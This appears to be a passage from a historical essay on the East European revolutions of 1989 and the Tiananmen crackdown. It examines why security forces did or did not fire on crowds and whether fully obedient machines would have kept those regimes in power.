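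In a speech to the district police chiefs on 21 October, Dickel said that he would like nothing better than to beat up the "scoundrels" himself, and that shooting and putting tanks outside the party headquarters would be the simplest thing to do. He gave the political situation after forty years of East Germany as his reason for holding back. He also mentioned signs of softening and cold feet in the ranks, but did not give them as the reason for restraint.

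Dickel had a motive to sound tough, since he was explaining to his subordinates why he had held them back. He also wrongly believed that his opponents were a secret organisation with a single strategy and a good intelligence service, and that they were starting to attack weapons stores and hoped to provoke the police. Süß argues that this exaggerated picture encouraged caution. Because Dickel thought the opposition was arming itself, he had reason to fear that one shot would start a battle.

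### Explanations for the restraint

Martin Sabrow's edited volume *1989 und die Rolle der Gewalt* ("1989 and the Role of Force", 2012) offers several explanations for the absence of bloodshed. *Recent Studies on the 1989 Revolutions in Eastern Europe* (Pavlenko and Ruggenthaler, 2015) reviews it with two other books and finds the events far more complex than just a logical consequence of Gorbachev's reforms. Other historians put more weight on Moscow. Gehler (2017), for example, thinks Central Europe escaped a Chinese-style crackdown because Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

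Paralysis among the leaders fits part of what happened in Leipzig. Honecker could not be reached, Krenz called back too late, and within days their colleagues turned on Honecker. But the leaders' inaction left the order to stop the march in place. Paralysis explains why nobody in Berlin overruled the retreat or sent heavier forces, but not why Straßenburg and Hackenberg retreated.

Jens Gieseke, a historian of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, argues that it was structurally incapable of putting down the revolution. Events that autumn support him. The Stasi tried intimidation and informers against the new opposition groups, but according to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv this no longer kept the groups under control. These methods were even less useful against tens of thousands of people who belonged to no group. A loyal force can still lack the means to do what its leaders want, so replacing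 its men with obedient machines would help only if the machines could also do something the men could not.

Bernd Schäfer stresses the consequences that East Germany would have faced abroad for a Chinese-style crackdown. Süß gives details. The country owed the West about 14 billion dollars net in 1989, with a large share due at short notice. It could expect a stop on credit and sanctions like those that followed martial law in Poland, without Soviet help to make up for them. It had also signed international commitments on human rights, and among its allies probably only Romania would have openly welcomed a crackdown. These consequences would have been much the same whether men or machines did the shooting. The prospect of them did not prevent the beatings of 7 October, though, even with Gorbachev and other foreign guests in the city. The leadership seems to have thought that the foreign reaction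 to beatings would be bearable, so fear of that reaction is a better explanation for why nobody went further.

The leaders also worried about the reaction at home. At a Politburo meeting on 12 September, Günter Mittag, standing in for Honecker, warned the Stasi not to annoy "the mass of the population". Süß thinks events justified the concern, because the violence in Dresden and Berlin won the demonstrators the support of people who had kept quiet until then.

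Sabrow's volume also points to a changed view of violence, but the evidence for this is mixed. In November 1980 Honecker told the Polish ambassador that bloodshed was a last resort, but necessary if a communist state's power was at stake. In June 1989 the East German parliament endorsed the crackdown in Beijing, and Honecker's wife Margot, the education minister, spoke of defending socialism with weapons in hand. None of this suggests that the leaders had come to think shooting was wrong. They were more hesitant about using force themselves, which Süß attributes to a loss of faith in communist doctrine.

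A rejection of violence is easier to find among the demonstrators. Maubach describes how they made non-violence their central demand. They carried candles, and the opposition's leaflet, addressed to both sides, read "We are one people". Hackenberg's order allowed the police to act only in response to an attack, so the demonstrators' restraint gave them no grounds to act. Maubach suggests that the appeal may also have reached men who no longer felt loyal to the state.

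Süß considers the SED's decisions, and its failure to make others, the main reason the security forces held back. This is hard to dispute for the weeks after 9 October. But on the evening of 9 October, a police general, a minister and an acting regional party secretary made the decisions, and they were responding to a crowd they had no means of dispersing.

### What obedient machines would have changed that night

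The size of the crowd stopped the operation first. Straßenburg had 8,000 men and a plan to push people aside, but he faced almost nine marchers for every man. Shooting might still have cleared the road, but nobody with authority ordered it. Refusal would have mattered only if the men had been ordered to shoot, or to charge with batons while so outnumbered. Refusal might well have stopped either action, and the half-empty militia companies are a reason to think so.

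Obedience alone would therefore have changed little. Suppose that machines with the same strength and equipment had replaced all 8,000 men. Straßenburg would have had a few hundred more units, because some of the men stayed at home, but Wagner would still have seen no way of forcing the crowd off the road. The same commanders would probably have called the machines back. The main doubt is whether Straßenburg retreated partly because he expected his men to break. If he did, certain obedience might have persuaded him to attack. Hertle's evidence suggests that the size of the crowd was the reason, but a commander's estimate of what he can do against a crowd always includes some guess about how his own side will behave.

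Machines better than riot police at moving crowds could have made a larger difference. Honecker had already demanded that the party prevent further unrest, Dickel had approved the plan, and the police had used force repeatedly in the preceding week. But the commanders had no practical way to carry out the order against 70,000 people without a massacre. Machines that could block the ring road and drive people back with water or gas might have given them one.

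Lethal machines would have needed an order that nobody gave. Honecker, the strongest advocate of a hard line, signed a ban on firearms four days later. Surveillance machines might have helped by correcting the forecast of 50,000 marchers, since Berlin could then have sent more men, but the ministry saw the crowd on its cameras and still could not stop it.

Maubach thinks a violent end to the march would have gravely weakened the small civil rights movement and probably kept the regime alive a little longer. If she is right, effective crowd-control machines could have kept the SED in power past 1 January 1990, provided they could also control the next Monday's march and protests in other cities. But she thinks East Germany would still have collapsed before long, partly because force could hardly have contained the mass departures. That makes survival to 1995 much less likely.

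## Did the leaders of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria ever order their forces to shoot?

None of these three governments is known to have ordered its forces to fire on crowds in its capital in the autumn of 1989. In Czechoslovakia, the defence minister offered military force and the party leadership turned him down. In Hungary, the party was negotiating with the opposition, and in Bulgaria, senior officials removed their leader before large crowds formed.

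Leaders may hold back because they do not want to use force, or because they think the consequences would be too damaging for them. They may also hold back because they expect their men to disobey and fear that an ignored order would end their rule. Machines that always obey would affect the decision only if the leaders feared disobedience.

### The Prague police before November

Czechoslovak police had been breaking up demonstrations all year. Vávra's *Demonstrace v roce 1989 z pohledu Veřejné bezpečnosti a polská inspirace* ("The Demonstrations of 1989 from the Police Point of View, and Polish Inspiration") draws on the files of the uniformed police. In January the police clashed five times with people commemorating Jan Palach, a student who had burned himself to death in 1969 after the Soviet-led invasion. They used water cannon, and in their own evaluation they praised the People's Militia,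 the Czechoslovak party's force of armed workers, for its help. After a protest on May Day, the Prague police proposed three levels of response. The mildest used the police alone, the next added the militia, and the toughest brought in a special riot regiment with water cannon and armoured carriers.

The police were less confident about larger crowds. In January they warned of serious trouble if protests grew or broke out in several places at once, especially in provincial cities, where their equipment was even worse. The interior ministry's finance department rejected a request for more equipment. Approval for a modest increase came only on 28 September. The riot regiment would get 150 more men between September 1990 and December 1991. The police would also get 1,000 sets of adapted ice-hockey gear and 150 protective vests from the United States, bought through a Swiss firm because of an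 embargo. The last big demonstration before November, on 28 October, drew about 3,000 people by the police count.

The files also contain complaints from the commander of the riot regiment, after the demonstrations of August and October, that the city police stopped working as soon as his men moved in. In October the crews of the city's prisoner buses refused to take people whose only offence was ignoring an order to leave. This was a mild form of refusal, and the regiment still cleared the square. Its commander praised his men's determination.

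### The beating of 17 November

According to the chronology in *The Democratic Revolution in Czechoslovakia* (Precan and Paton, 1999), about 25,000 people attended an authorised student demonstration in Prague on 17 November. It marked fifty years since the death of Jan Opletal, a student victim of the Nazi occupation. Afterwards a procession set off for Wenceslas Square. The chronology puts its size at about 50,000, while a secret interior ministry report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive puts it at about 5,000. Police blocked the marchers on Národní třída, near the square. Many people got away, but the police hemmed in about 2,000 and beat many of them severely. Hundreds were injured, but nobody died.

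The police had official orders to block the way to Wenceslas Square and not to attack. According to Krol, whose undergraduate thesis relies heavily on former officials' memoirs, the party leader Miloš Jakeš had repeated that morning that there must be no intervention. Who turned the blockade into an attack is disputed. The interior ministry later named Miroslav Štěpán, the Prague party secretary, who had demanded that order be restored on the street. Krol writes that Štěpán told the police to leave gaps so that people could go home.

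At least one policeman acted on his own. His reserve unit had not taken part in the operation, which was already over. A woman asked him whether the candles he was stamping out bothered him. He asked the colleagues on his bus for a baton, got no response, went back without one and struck her head repeatedly against a pillar. A military court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

Human enforcers can therefore do more or less than their orders require. Machines that followed the official instruction exactly would have blocked the street and hurt nobody. The opposition would then have lacked the event that *The End of the Communist Régime in Czechoslovakia* (Tůma, 2007) calls the immediate impetus for the regime's fall. Another occasion might have come soon, since dissidents were planning a demonstration for 10 December. But if a commander did order the attack, machines would have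 carried it out as the police did, and the public would have been just as angry.

Students and actors went on strike the next day, and a false report that the police had killed a student spread quickly. On 20 November more than 100,000 people gathered on Wenceslas Square. Roberts counts Prague among the places where violence by the security forces made things worse for those responsible.

A day later 150,000 people filled the square without police interference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *KEY EVENTS IN 1989*. Krol writes that on the evening of 20 November the Presidium, the Czechoslovak party's equivalent of a Politburo, had instructed the police not to intervene again, so their inaction does not show that they had become unwilling to act.

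### The militia and the army

The Presidium still had the militia, and on 19 November it told local party committees to have militiamen ready to keep protesters out of the factories. The order appears in the Center for History and New Media's *Teleprint from CC CPCz to First Secretary CC CPS*, with a commentary that describes local militiamen as unwilling to mobilise against students who were often the same age as their own children. This is the most direct Czechoslovak evidence that enforcers refused, but it is much weaker than Hertle's attendance figures for the Leipzig militia because the commentary names no unit and gives no numbers.

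Some militiamen certainly obeyed Jakeš's orders, and units from various parts of the country travelled to Prague. He had summoned about 4,000 men, a small force against crowds of this size. According to Precan and Paton's chronology, the leadership withdrew them on the evening of 22 November, so we don't know whether they would have attacked. The militia was also in poor shape by then. Bašta writes in *Lidové milice* ("People's Militias") that its members looked rather ridiculous in their shabby uniforms, though thousands of guns remained in its warehouses.

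The army was a more serious option. On 23 November the General Staff finished preparing a military strike against the demonstrators and the centres of the opposition, according to Precan and Paton. The next day Milan Václavík, the defence minister, offered to provide special forces. Krol reports that he had already proposed military action twice, to the government on 20 November and to the Presidium, which firmly rejected it, on 22 November. The evidence for those two proposals is weaker than for the offer of 24 November.

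Václavík's offer counts against the idea that the leaders did not ask because they expected refusal. As defence minister, he was better placed than most of his colleagues to judge whether soldiers would obey, and he was the one who wanted to use them, though he could have been wrong. His offer of special forces may also mean that he trusted picked units more than ordinary conscripts. The same day, Alexander Dubček, the party leader during the reforms of 1968, publicly appealed to the army, police and militia to join the demonstrators.

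No Czechoslovak unit is known to have refused an order to attack a crowd in November 1989. The police carried out such orders until 17 November, and the leadership gave none after that. The militia was reportedly reluctant and might not have obeyed a later order, but the army's reliability was never tested.

### Why the Central Committee chose a political solution

The Czechoslovak party's Central Committee met on 24 November to decide what to do. Prime Minister Ladislav Adamec set out the alternatives in a speech published in translation in 1999 as *Speech by Premier Ladislav Adamec at an extraordinary session*. According to the Wilson Center's summary, the speech explains the reasons for non-violence more clearly than almost any other party document.

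Adamec said one course was to stop all protests at once and prevent the coming general strike, by force if necessary, but he preferred to make concessions. He accepted that stopping the protests this way might bring calm to the streets, "if only temporarily", but he expected the situation to explode again later with even less predictable results. The police action of 17 November had already radicalised young people, united separate groups against the party and damaged its authority. Czechoslovakia could no longer count on the support of other socialist countries and had to expect a political and economic boycott by the West.

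In the published extracts, Adamec does not mention any danger that soldiers or policemen would disobey. His argument assumes that they would obey, since a crackdown that the troops refused to carry out could not have brought even temporary calm. This evidence is not conclusive, because he was speaking to a large party meeting, where it would have been awkward to call the army unreliable, and he was already negotiating with the opposition, which gave him his own reasons to argue against force. Still, the extracts record what a participant in the decision said at the time, and every objection in them concerns what would happen after the forces had obeyed.

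Obedient machines would not have answered these objections. As in East Germany, the reaction abroad would have been the same whether people or machines cleared the streets. Less lethal equipment would not have made much difference either, because the operation of 17 November killed nobody and still turned the country against the party. Machines might have made a second explosion less frightening, since they could have stayed on the streets for months. But Adamec also worried that force would drive the young away from the party for good.

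Jakeš and the whole Presidium resigned that day, and the committee chose Karel Urbánek, a little-known official, as the new leader. In later interviews quoted in Deník N's *Příslib kompromisu nestačil* (2019) ("The Promise of a Compromise Was Not Enough"), Urbánek claimed he had taken the post on condition that nothing would be solved by force. He said his signature would have been enough to send tanks and militia into the cities, and that people around him pressed him to sign. He thought force could have kept the regime going for a month or two, perhaps three, before it collapsed in political and economic isolation, without an ally in Europe.

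Urbánek had an interest in being remembered as the man who prevented bloodshed. Matěj Bílý, a historian at the Czech institute that studies the communist period, tells Deník N that Urbánek greatly exaggerates his role. Bílý thinks that only Jakeš's leadership could have ordered force, and that it understood events in the neighbouring countries had made force unacceptable. Moscow had also let the Czechoslovak communists know that it did not want violence. Bílý and Urbánek disagree about who decided against force, but neither attributes the decision to fear of mutiny.

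Urbánek estimated that a crackdown would have kept the regime in power for two or three months from late November, past the first test date of 1 January 1990 but nowhere near the second, 1 January 1995. He was guessing long after the event, but about a crackdown in which human soldiers obeyed. If that would have preserved the regime for only a few months, a crackdown by machines would have had to overcome the same isolation. In fact, parliament removed the party's leading role from the constitution on 29 November.

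### Hungary's negotiated exit

Hungary's rulers had police, an army and a Workers' Militia, and Soviet troops were stationed in the country. They were still prepared to use force in June 1988, when police in Budapest broke up a demonstration on the anniversary of the execution of Imre Nagy, the prime minister during the 1956 revolution. Exactly a year later, more than 100,000 people attended Nagy's ceremonial reburial, and members of the government stood beside his coffin.

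By then Hungary's ruling party had changed course. In May 1988 it had replaced János Kádár, its leader since 1956, with Károly Grósz. In February 1989 the Central Committee accepted a multiparty system, and in June formal talks with the opposition began. The leadership feared that falling wages and rising prices would cause an upheaval. Prime Minister Miklós Németh had warned publicly in December 1988 that without a market economy the country faced either social catastrophe or "a long, slow death". Reformers in the party hoped that by sharing power early they would keep much of it.

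Grósz wanted more limited reform, a "one-party pluralism" in which different views would compete inside the ruling party. In November 1988 he warned a rally of party activists of a "white terror" if they did not stand up to their opponents. The phrase recalled the killing of communists after the failed Hungarian revolution of 1919. Such talk could have helped justify a crackdown, but none followed, and Grósz remained party leader while the negotiations went ahead.

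The most explicit prediction in the three countries that soldiers would refuse to shoot came from Imre Pozsgay, the best-known reformer in Hungary's leadership. He told the party's general secretary that a Hungarian soldier ordered to shoot at his own people would either shoot his commander or go home to his mother. If the general secretary believed him, obedient machines would have removed one reason for restraint. But Pozsgay opposed a crackdown anyway. In January 1989 he had publicly called the events of 1956 a popular uprising, when the party still officially called them a counter-revolution. He had good reason to tell a colleague that using force was impossible, so his remark is better evidence of how reformers argued than of what Hungarian soldiers would have done.

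In Hungary, no one tested whether soldiers would obey an order to shoot. The party and the opposition negotiated a settlement, and none of the large demonstrations of 1989 forced a commander to choose between retreating and attacking. In October parliament dissolved the Workers' Militia, which leaders planning a crackdown would have wanted to keep.

Machines delivered shortly before the autumn of 1989 would have gone to Hungarian leaders who had already decided to give up the party's monopoly on power. Grósz might have made more use of them in 1988, but he would still have had to win over the reformers in his leadership.

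### Bulgaria's palace coup

The Bulgarian government did use lethal force in 1989, though not against the crowds in Sofia. Since the winter of 1984–85 it had been forcing the country's Turkish minority to take Bulgarian names. When ethnic Turks protested in May 1989, security forces fired on some of the demonstrations and killed several people. More than 300,000 Turks left for Turkey that summer. Zhivkov therefore had men who would shoot at civilians, but they might have been less willing to shoot at ethnic Bulgarians, because many of them had no close ties to the Turkish villages.

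In Bulgaria, Todor Zhivkov's colleagues removed him before he had to decide whether to order his forces to shoot. On 24 October Petar Mladenov, the foreign minister, resigned with a letter that attacked Zhivkov's rule. Two days later police in Sofia beat environmental activists, which embarrassed the government because foreign delegates were in the city for a conference on the environment. Mladenov and his allies secured Moscow's approval and won over Dobri Dzhurov, the defence minister, so Zhivkov could not count on the army. The Central Committee accepted Zhivkov's resignation on 10 November, eight days before the first mass rally in Sofia.

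No crowd forced Zhivkov out, and the plot against him did not require any soldier or policeman to refuse an order. Automated forces could have helped him only if they had obeyed him personally against most of the Politburo.

On 14 December demonstrators surrounded the parliament in Sofia and demanded that it remove the Communist Party's leading role from the constitution at once. Mladenov came out to calm them, and they jeered. A camera recorded him saying that the best thing would be to let the tanks come, but none came. The opposition made the recording public in June 1990, during the first free election campaign. Mladenov, by then president, at first called it a fake, but experts found it genuine and he resigned in July.

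He made the remark in the heat of the moment, and it was not an order. But it shows that he had thought of using force, and nothing in it suggests that he doubted the tank crews. He had the defence minister's support, but when faced with a crowd he went back to the concession he had announced a few days earlier.

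## What happened in Romania and China, where the order was given?

In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu sent soldiers with live ammunition against crowds in Timișoara and Bucharest. Six months earlier Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, had done the same in Beijing. Soldiers killed demonstrators in both countries. The Chinese army kept obeying until it had retaken the capital, but the Romanian army changed sides after five days, and Ceaușescu fell within hours. Of the six East European governments, his is the most likely to have fallen because its enforcers stopped obeying.

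### Five days of obedience in Romania

The protests in Timișoara began over the authorities' attempt to evict László Tőkés from his church. Tőkés, a pastor from Romania's Hungarian minority, had criticised a government plan to level thousands of villages. From 15 December Hungarian parishioners surrounded the building to protect him, and ethnic Romanians soon joined them, according to the Center for History and New Media's *The Unique Experience of Romania*. By the evening of 16 December people were shouting anti-communist slogans, and some tried to burn down the local party headquarters. The Securitate, Romania's secret police, used tear gas and water cannon, while the regular police beat and arrested rioters.

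On 17 December rioters broke into the party building. The police and the Securitate could no longer control the city, so the government sent in the army. Vasile Milea, the defence minister, at first sent soldiers without live ammunition, which angered Ceaușescu. After eight that evening there was heavy shooting across much of the city. Some early reports gave a death toll of 12,000. The true number was far lower, and The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989, a website, notes that correcting the figure later obscured the fact that a massacre had taken place.

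Ceaușescu left for a visit to Iran the next day. In Timișoara, about 30 young men defied the curfew and sang a banned patriotic song near the cathedral. The security forces fired on them and killed some, but the revolt continued. On 19 December officials toured the factories and failed to persuade the workers to go back to work. A day later some 100,000 people occupied the central square, chanting that the army was on their side. The prime minister met a delegation and agreed to free most of the people arrested, but he refused the main demand, Ceaușescu's resignation.

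The government also tried to use outsiders, sending factory workers by train from Oltenia, another region, to Timișoara. One of them said his boss and a party official had handed out wooden clubs and told the men that Hungarians and "hooligans" were devastating the city. When the workers arrived, they found this was untrue, and after a brief encounter they joined the protest.

Back in Bucharest, Ceaușescu held a mass rally on 21 December to condemn the uprising. Party officials had bused in many of the crowd of roughly 100,000, threatening them with dismissal if they refused. Just over a minute into his speech, shouting and screaming broke out. Censors cut the live television broadcast, but viewers had already seen him stop speaking and stare at the crowd. When he resumed, he promised higher wages and pensions.

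After the rally, protests spread through the city centre. Soldiers, tank crews, anti-terrorist troops and plainclothes Securitate officers attacked the demonstrators, and an armoured carrier drove into a crowd. The shooting went on until after three in the morning, and by then the survivors had fled. Florin Filipoiu, a physician who took part in the protests, later said it was an illusion that the army had been on the revolutionaries' side.

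Both the army and the Securitate had shot demonstrators dead, but army officers had a motive to deny the army's part afterwards. In a speech on 22 December, an army captain, Mihail Lupoi, blamed the Securitate alone for the earlier killings. Until that morning, Romanian conscripts had obeyed orders to fire on demonstrators, which many people assume soldiers in 1989 would not do.

### The morning of 22 December

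Before seven o'clock Elena Ceaușescu, the leader's wife and a senior party figure, heard that large columns of workers were marching from the factories to the centre. Police barricades did not stop them. By 9.30 they had filled University Square, and soldiers and policemen who returned to the area began to join them.

At about the same time Milea died of a gunshot wound. Officials announced that he had betrayed the country and killed himself. His family and several junior officers believed that the Securitate had shot him, but investigators concluded in 2005 that he had shot himself. Many people thought at the time that he had hesitated to carry out an order to fire on the crowds, although tanks had gone into the centre that morning. Many ordinary soldiers believed that Ceaușescu had had their minister murdered, and almost all of them went over to the crowd.

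Ceaușescu appointed General Victor Stănculescu to replace Milea. At 10.51 state television announced a national state of emergency, with all army units on standby and a ban on gatherings of more than five people, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The National Television Tower during the Romanian Revolution*. Hundreds of thousands of people were already in the streets. Stănculescu ordered the troops back to their quarters without telling Ceaușescu, then persuaded him to leave by helicopter. Demonstrators stormed the party headquarters, and the soldiers there let them in. The helicopter left shortly after noon. Stănculescu later said that he had faced two possible firing squads, Ceaușescu's and the revolution's.

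Accounts differ on whether the soldiers changed sides before or after Stănculescu's order, and both versions are probably partly right. Some soldiers were joining the crowd before Stănculescu became minister, and his order then took much of the remaining force off the streets.

Machines would have prevented the soldiers' defection, because they would have had no loyalty to Milea and would not have reacted to a rumour that Ceaușescu had killed him. Stănculescu, however, was the minister in charge of the army and used its chain of command, so machines that took orders through his ministry would have gone back to their barracks when he told them to. To save Ceaușescu, the machines would have had to take orders from him personally.

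### The dead, and the dispute over a coup

A widely cited count puts the dead at 1,104, of whom 162 died before Ceaușescu fled and 942 afterwards. The German broadcaster DW gives up to 1,290 killed and more than 3,000 injured, while Romania Insider's *Bloody repression, down-with-the-dictator slogans & unknown terrorists* gives 709 killed and almost 2,200 injured. The counts probably differ in which deaths they include. There is much less doubt that most victims died after Ceaușescu fled, when he no longer commanded the army.

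Who killed them is harder to establish. Ursu and Bădilă argue in a scholarly article that a short and even bloodier "counter-revolution" followed the revolution, and they attribute this largely to Ceaușescu's tyrannical leadership and his Securitate. The opposing view is that no organised loyalist force existed and that frightened soldiers and armed civilians shot at each other. This certainly happened at Bucharest's Otopeni airport, where the troops on guard fired on soldiers sent to reinforce them. Forty soldiers and eight civilians died. Such mistakes don't rule out some loyalist gunmen elsewhere. If Ursu and Bădilă are right, part of the Securitate was more loyal than the army, but that was not enough to bring Ceaușescu back.

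Romanians also disagree about whether the revolution was a coup. The National Salvation Front, led by the former communist official Ion Iliescu, took power after Ceaușescu fled. Prosecutors charged Iliescu with crimes against humanity in April 2019, as Marinas (2019) reported for Reuters. He said he was innocent. Cătălin Ranco Pițu, the military prosecutor who signed the indictment, went further in a television interview and accused Iliescu and his allies of carrying out a military coup, according to Dumitrescu's *Romania’s former president Ion Iliescu confiscated the revolution, military prosecutor says*. Radio Romania International's *The 1989 Revolution Case File* reports that prosecutors had earlier concluded that a political and military command took full power shortly after Ceaușescu fled and that there was never a power vacuum.

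No court has settled the matter, and the case went back to the prosecutors in 2024. In October 2026 the European Court of Human Rights found that the investigation had been too slow and ineffective, and ordered Romania to pay 530,000 euros to 20 people who had survived gunshot wounds or lost relatives, according to *România, condamnată din nou la CEDO pentru Dosarul Revoluției* (2026) ("Romania Condemned Again at the European Court over the Revolution Case").

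The prosecutors' main finding concerns events after Ceaușescu left, so a popular revolt could still have driven him out before a group of officials and generals took over. Stănculescu's order came earlier and helped bring Ceaușescu down. But huge crowds had already filled the centre that morning and soldiers were joining them, so he looks more like a general who abandoned a losing side than one who started the revolt. If evidence showed that senior officers had planned the change in advance, Romania would look more like Bulgaria, and machines would have helped Ceaușescu as little as they would have helped Zhivkov.

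### Deng's order and General Xu's refusal

Students had been demonstrating in Beijing since mid-April 1989 and had occupied Tiananmen Square. On 17 May Deng decided to impose martial law. According to Torigian's *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026), Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, accepted the decision but refused to enforce it.

The leadership planned an initial force of 50,000 troops, including about 15,000 from the 38th Group Army, an elite formation based some 90 miles from Beijing. Its commander, Major General Xu Qinxian, was in a Beijing hospital with kidney stones when his superiors summoned him on 18 May. They gave him the order orally. The historian Wu Renhua suggests in The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) that they may have called generals in one at a time to stop them sharing their doubts.

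Much more is now known about Xu's refusal because a six-hour video of his court martial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The trial took place on 17 March 1990, as Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) notes. Two historians of the protests, Jeremy Brown and Timothy Brook, told The New York Times they saw no reason to doubt the video's authenticity.

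*The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a condensed English transcript from Human Rights in China, gives Xu's version of the meeting. His superiors told him to have his men in Beijing by 20 May, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. Xu replied that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. If the government had to use force, he said, the police and the paramilitary People's Armed Police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that soldiers in a war know where the enemy is, but that here good and bad people were mixed together. He told the generals that his superiors could appoint him and could also dismiss him.

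Earlier accounts made Xu sound more defiant. Jacobs and Buckley (2014), in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, quoted him as telling a historian that he would rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history. The trial shows a narrower refusal. Xu telephoned the order to the 38th Army's political commissar and did nothing to hold back the troops. He said that the army as a unit should carry out the order, but that he was unwilling to take part himself. Fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops after all, but Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the party's Central Military Commission, had decided the previous night to remove him. Xu was defending himself in court and had reason to minimise what he had done, but Torigian also accepts that he passed on the order and later changed his mind.

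The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison. His army still went to Beijing, setting off without him on 20 May, but his refusal fed rumours that officers of the 38th Army had resigned en masse. Jacobs and Buckley report that the leaders feared further dissent and so mobilised an enormous force.

### Two attempts to enter Beijing

The first attempt failed. As word of martial law spread, tens of thousands of residents went out to block the main intersections. Chen Guang, then a 17-year-old soldier, told Jacobs and Buckley that a convoy of 10,000 men was stuck for three days on Chang'an Avenue, the road that leads to the square. Students and residents brought the soldiers food, took them to toilets and argued with them on the way there and back. The commanders worried that the men might waver and ordered them to withdraw.

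Most of these soldiers never had to decide whether to shoot, because their orders did not allow it. As in Leipzig five months later, a crowd defeated a force whose commanders would not use enough violence to get through. Machines with the same orders would have been stuck at the same intersections. Their one advantage would have been that nobody could have persuaded them to give up, so the commanders could have left them in place.

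The leadership then spent nearly two weeks preparing a second attempt. It kept the troops in camps on the outskirts, where they studied Deng's speeches and heard that a small subversive minority was trying to overthrow the party. Officers of the 38th Army had to condemn Xu and promise obedience. Between 180,000 and 250,000 troops gathered from across the country, more than 20 times the force that would face the marchers in Leipzig.

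Some senior military figures objected too. Seven retired generals signed a letter calling for a peaceful solution, and two retired marshals also appealed for one. Jiang Lin, a former army insider, described other letters in which commanders warned against using troops, according to MCLC's *Military insider warns*. Deng's allies disconnected many of the special telephones that connected senior officials. As late as 31 May, General Yang Baibing told officers that some comrades had "all kinds of views and doubts" about the operation.

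On 3 June the troops received orders to take the square by early the next morning "at any cost". According to Wu Renhua, the leaders approved live fire between 9.30 and 10 that night. Commanders passed this down orally, and it was unclear whether soldiers should shoot into the air or at people. The 38th Army, under a new commander, advanced from the west and opened fire at about 10.30, some ten kilometres from the square. Many people died at Muxidi, halfway there, where demonstrators had blocked a bridge with burning buses. Other units approached from other directions, and armoured vehicles broke through the barricades. Most of the killing took place on the approach roads. By about two in the morning the army had surrounded the square. The students who remained negotiated a safe exit, and by 5.30 the square was clear.

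Some officers still refused. Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division, kept most of his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended his radio was broken. One of his regiments went to the square anyway. The commander of an armoured column stopped at a barricade for 13 hours because he did not want to harm civilians. These refusals probably saved lives, but so many units were converging on the square that the operation did not depend on either commander.

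Other soldiers used more force than anyone had clearly ordered. Wang Yongli, who rode with the 38th Army, said men under attack from bricks and iron bars fired first into the air and then at the crowd. "No one said to shoot," he told Jacobs and Buckley. In a later report, the People's Armed Police complained of a shortage of tear gas, shields and helmets. Machines designed to disperse crowds might have cleared the roads with far fewer deaths, and soldiers' fear and anger would not have added to the violence.

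The number of dead remains uncertain. The official count is 241, including 23 soldiers and policemen, but nobody outside the government has been able to check its records. The Tiananmen Mothers, a group of victims' relatives, have identified 202 of the dead by name, which is a minimum because relatives could not search openly. Jacobs and Buckley give a range from hundreds of civilians to more than 1,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Losses in Tiananmen Square* (1989) put the number at 3,000, but it appeared only five months later.

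### Why one army held and the other did not

The human rights researcher Robin Munro wrote that China may have come closer to a "Romanian-style military revolt" than most people recognised, according to The National Interest's *Tiananmen*. *Tiananmen* also describes gun battles between rival units after the army had retaken the city, but the internal army documents that Jacobs and Buckley examined contradict this. The documents do support the broader point that many officers had doubts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ruling Party Fails to Win Loyalty of Fractious Army* describes a reluctant and divided army that the leaders had to coerce, and reports that they later purged moderate officers.

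Neither government depended on Soviet troops to protect it. ChinaFile's 1991 essay *The Anatomy of Collapse* calls this the essential difference between China and most of Eastern Europe. China's communists had won power in their own civil war. But Ceaușescu had kept his distance from Moscow for two decades, so the lack of Soviet backing cannot explain why his army changed sides and Deng's did not.

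Foreign debt does not explain it either. Romania had paid off its debt earlier that year, and China had no debt crisis. How Romania repaid the debt mattered more, because years of rationed food and heating had left Ceaușescu with very little support. In China, Deng's reforms had freed the peasants from collective farming and revived the economy, although inflation and corruption had angered people in the cities.

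The two cases differ most clearly in how senior officials and officers regarded the leader. China's leadership was openly split, and many people in the party and army opposed violence. Torigian argues that Deng prevailed because they saw him as the party's core and its natural military leader, so rejecting him would have meant rejecting the party to which they had given their lives. Even Zhao accepted Deng's right to decide. Scobell (2003), in *Why the People's Army Fired on the People*, also stresses the influence of a small group of elderly communists and the close ties between party and army. In Romania, senior commanders made no effort to keep their men loyal once they thought Ceaușescu was finished.

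Deng also had more time. When his first attempt failed, he could withdraw the troops, prepare them and try again. Ceaușescu had no second army waiting outside the city, and he had only one night between the shooting in Bucharest and the arrival of much larger crowds at his headquarters.

### The case for machines in each country

Romania provides the strongest argument that automated enforcement would have saved a regime. Ceaușescu had already ordered his forces to shoot, did not need Soviet permission and had no foreign loans to lose. But his forces stopped obeying him on 22 December, ten days before the first test date, 1 January 1990. If he had commanded the machines himself, they could probably have held the party headquarters that day and might have kept him in power into the new year.

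Reliable machines around the building might also have kept Stănculescu loyal. His remark about two firing squads suggests that he was trying to judge which side would win, and with the machines there he could have concluded that Ceaușescu would.

But killing protesters did not stop the protests in Timișoara. The army and Securitate killed people there on 17 and 18 December, and by 20 December the crowd had grown to 100,000 and factory workers were on strike. Machines would have had to do more than human soldiers had done there. In Bucharest they would have faced several times as many people, and clearing the streets could have meant killing thousands. Afterwards Ceaușescu would still have had to get the workers back into the factories. Survival until 1 January 1995 is therefore much less likely, even though the machines would have removed the immediate cause of his fall.

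In China the party stayed in power without automated enforcement. It replaced a reluctant commander within hours, isolated the troops from the people of Beijing and brought in far more units than it needed, so that some could hold back without stopping the rest. This took two weeks and relied on officers accepting Deng's authority. Automated enforcement would have been quicker and would have removed the danger that many more commanders might follow Xu's example, but it would not have changed the outcome.

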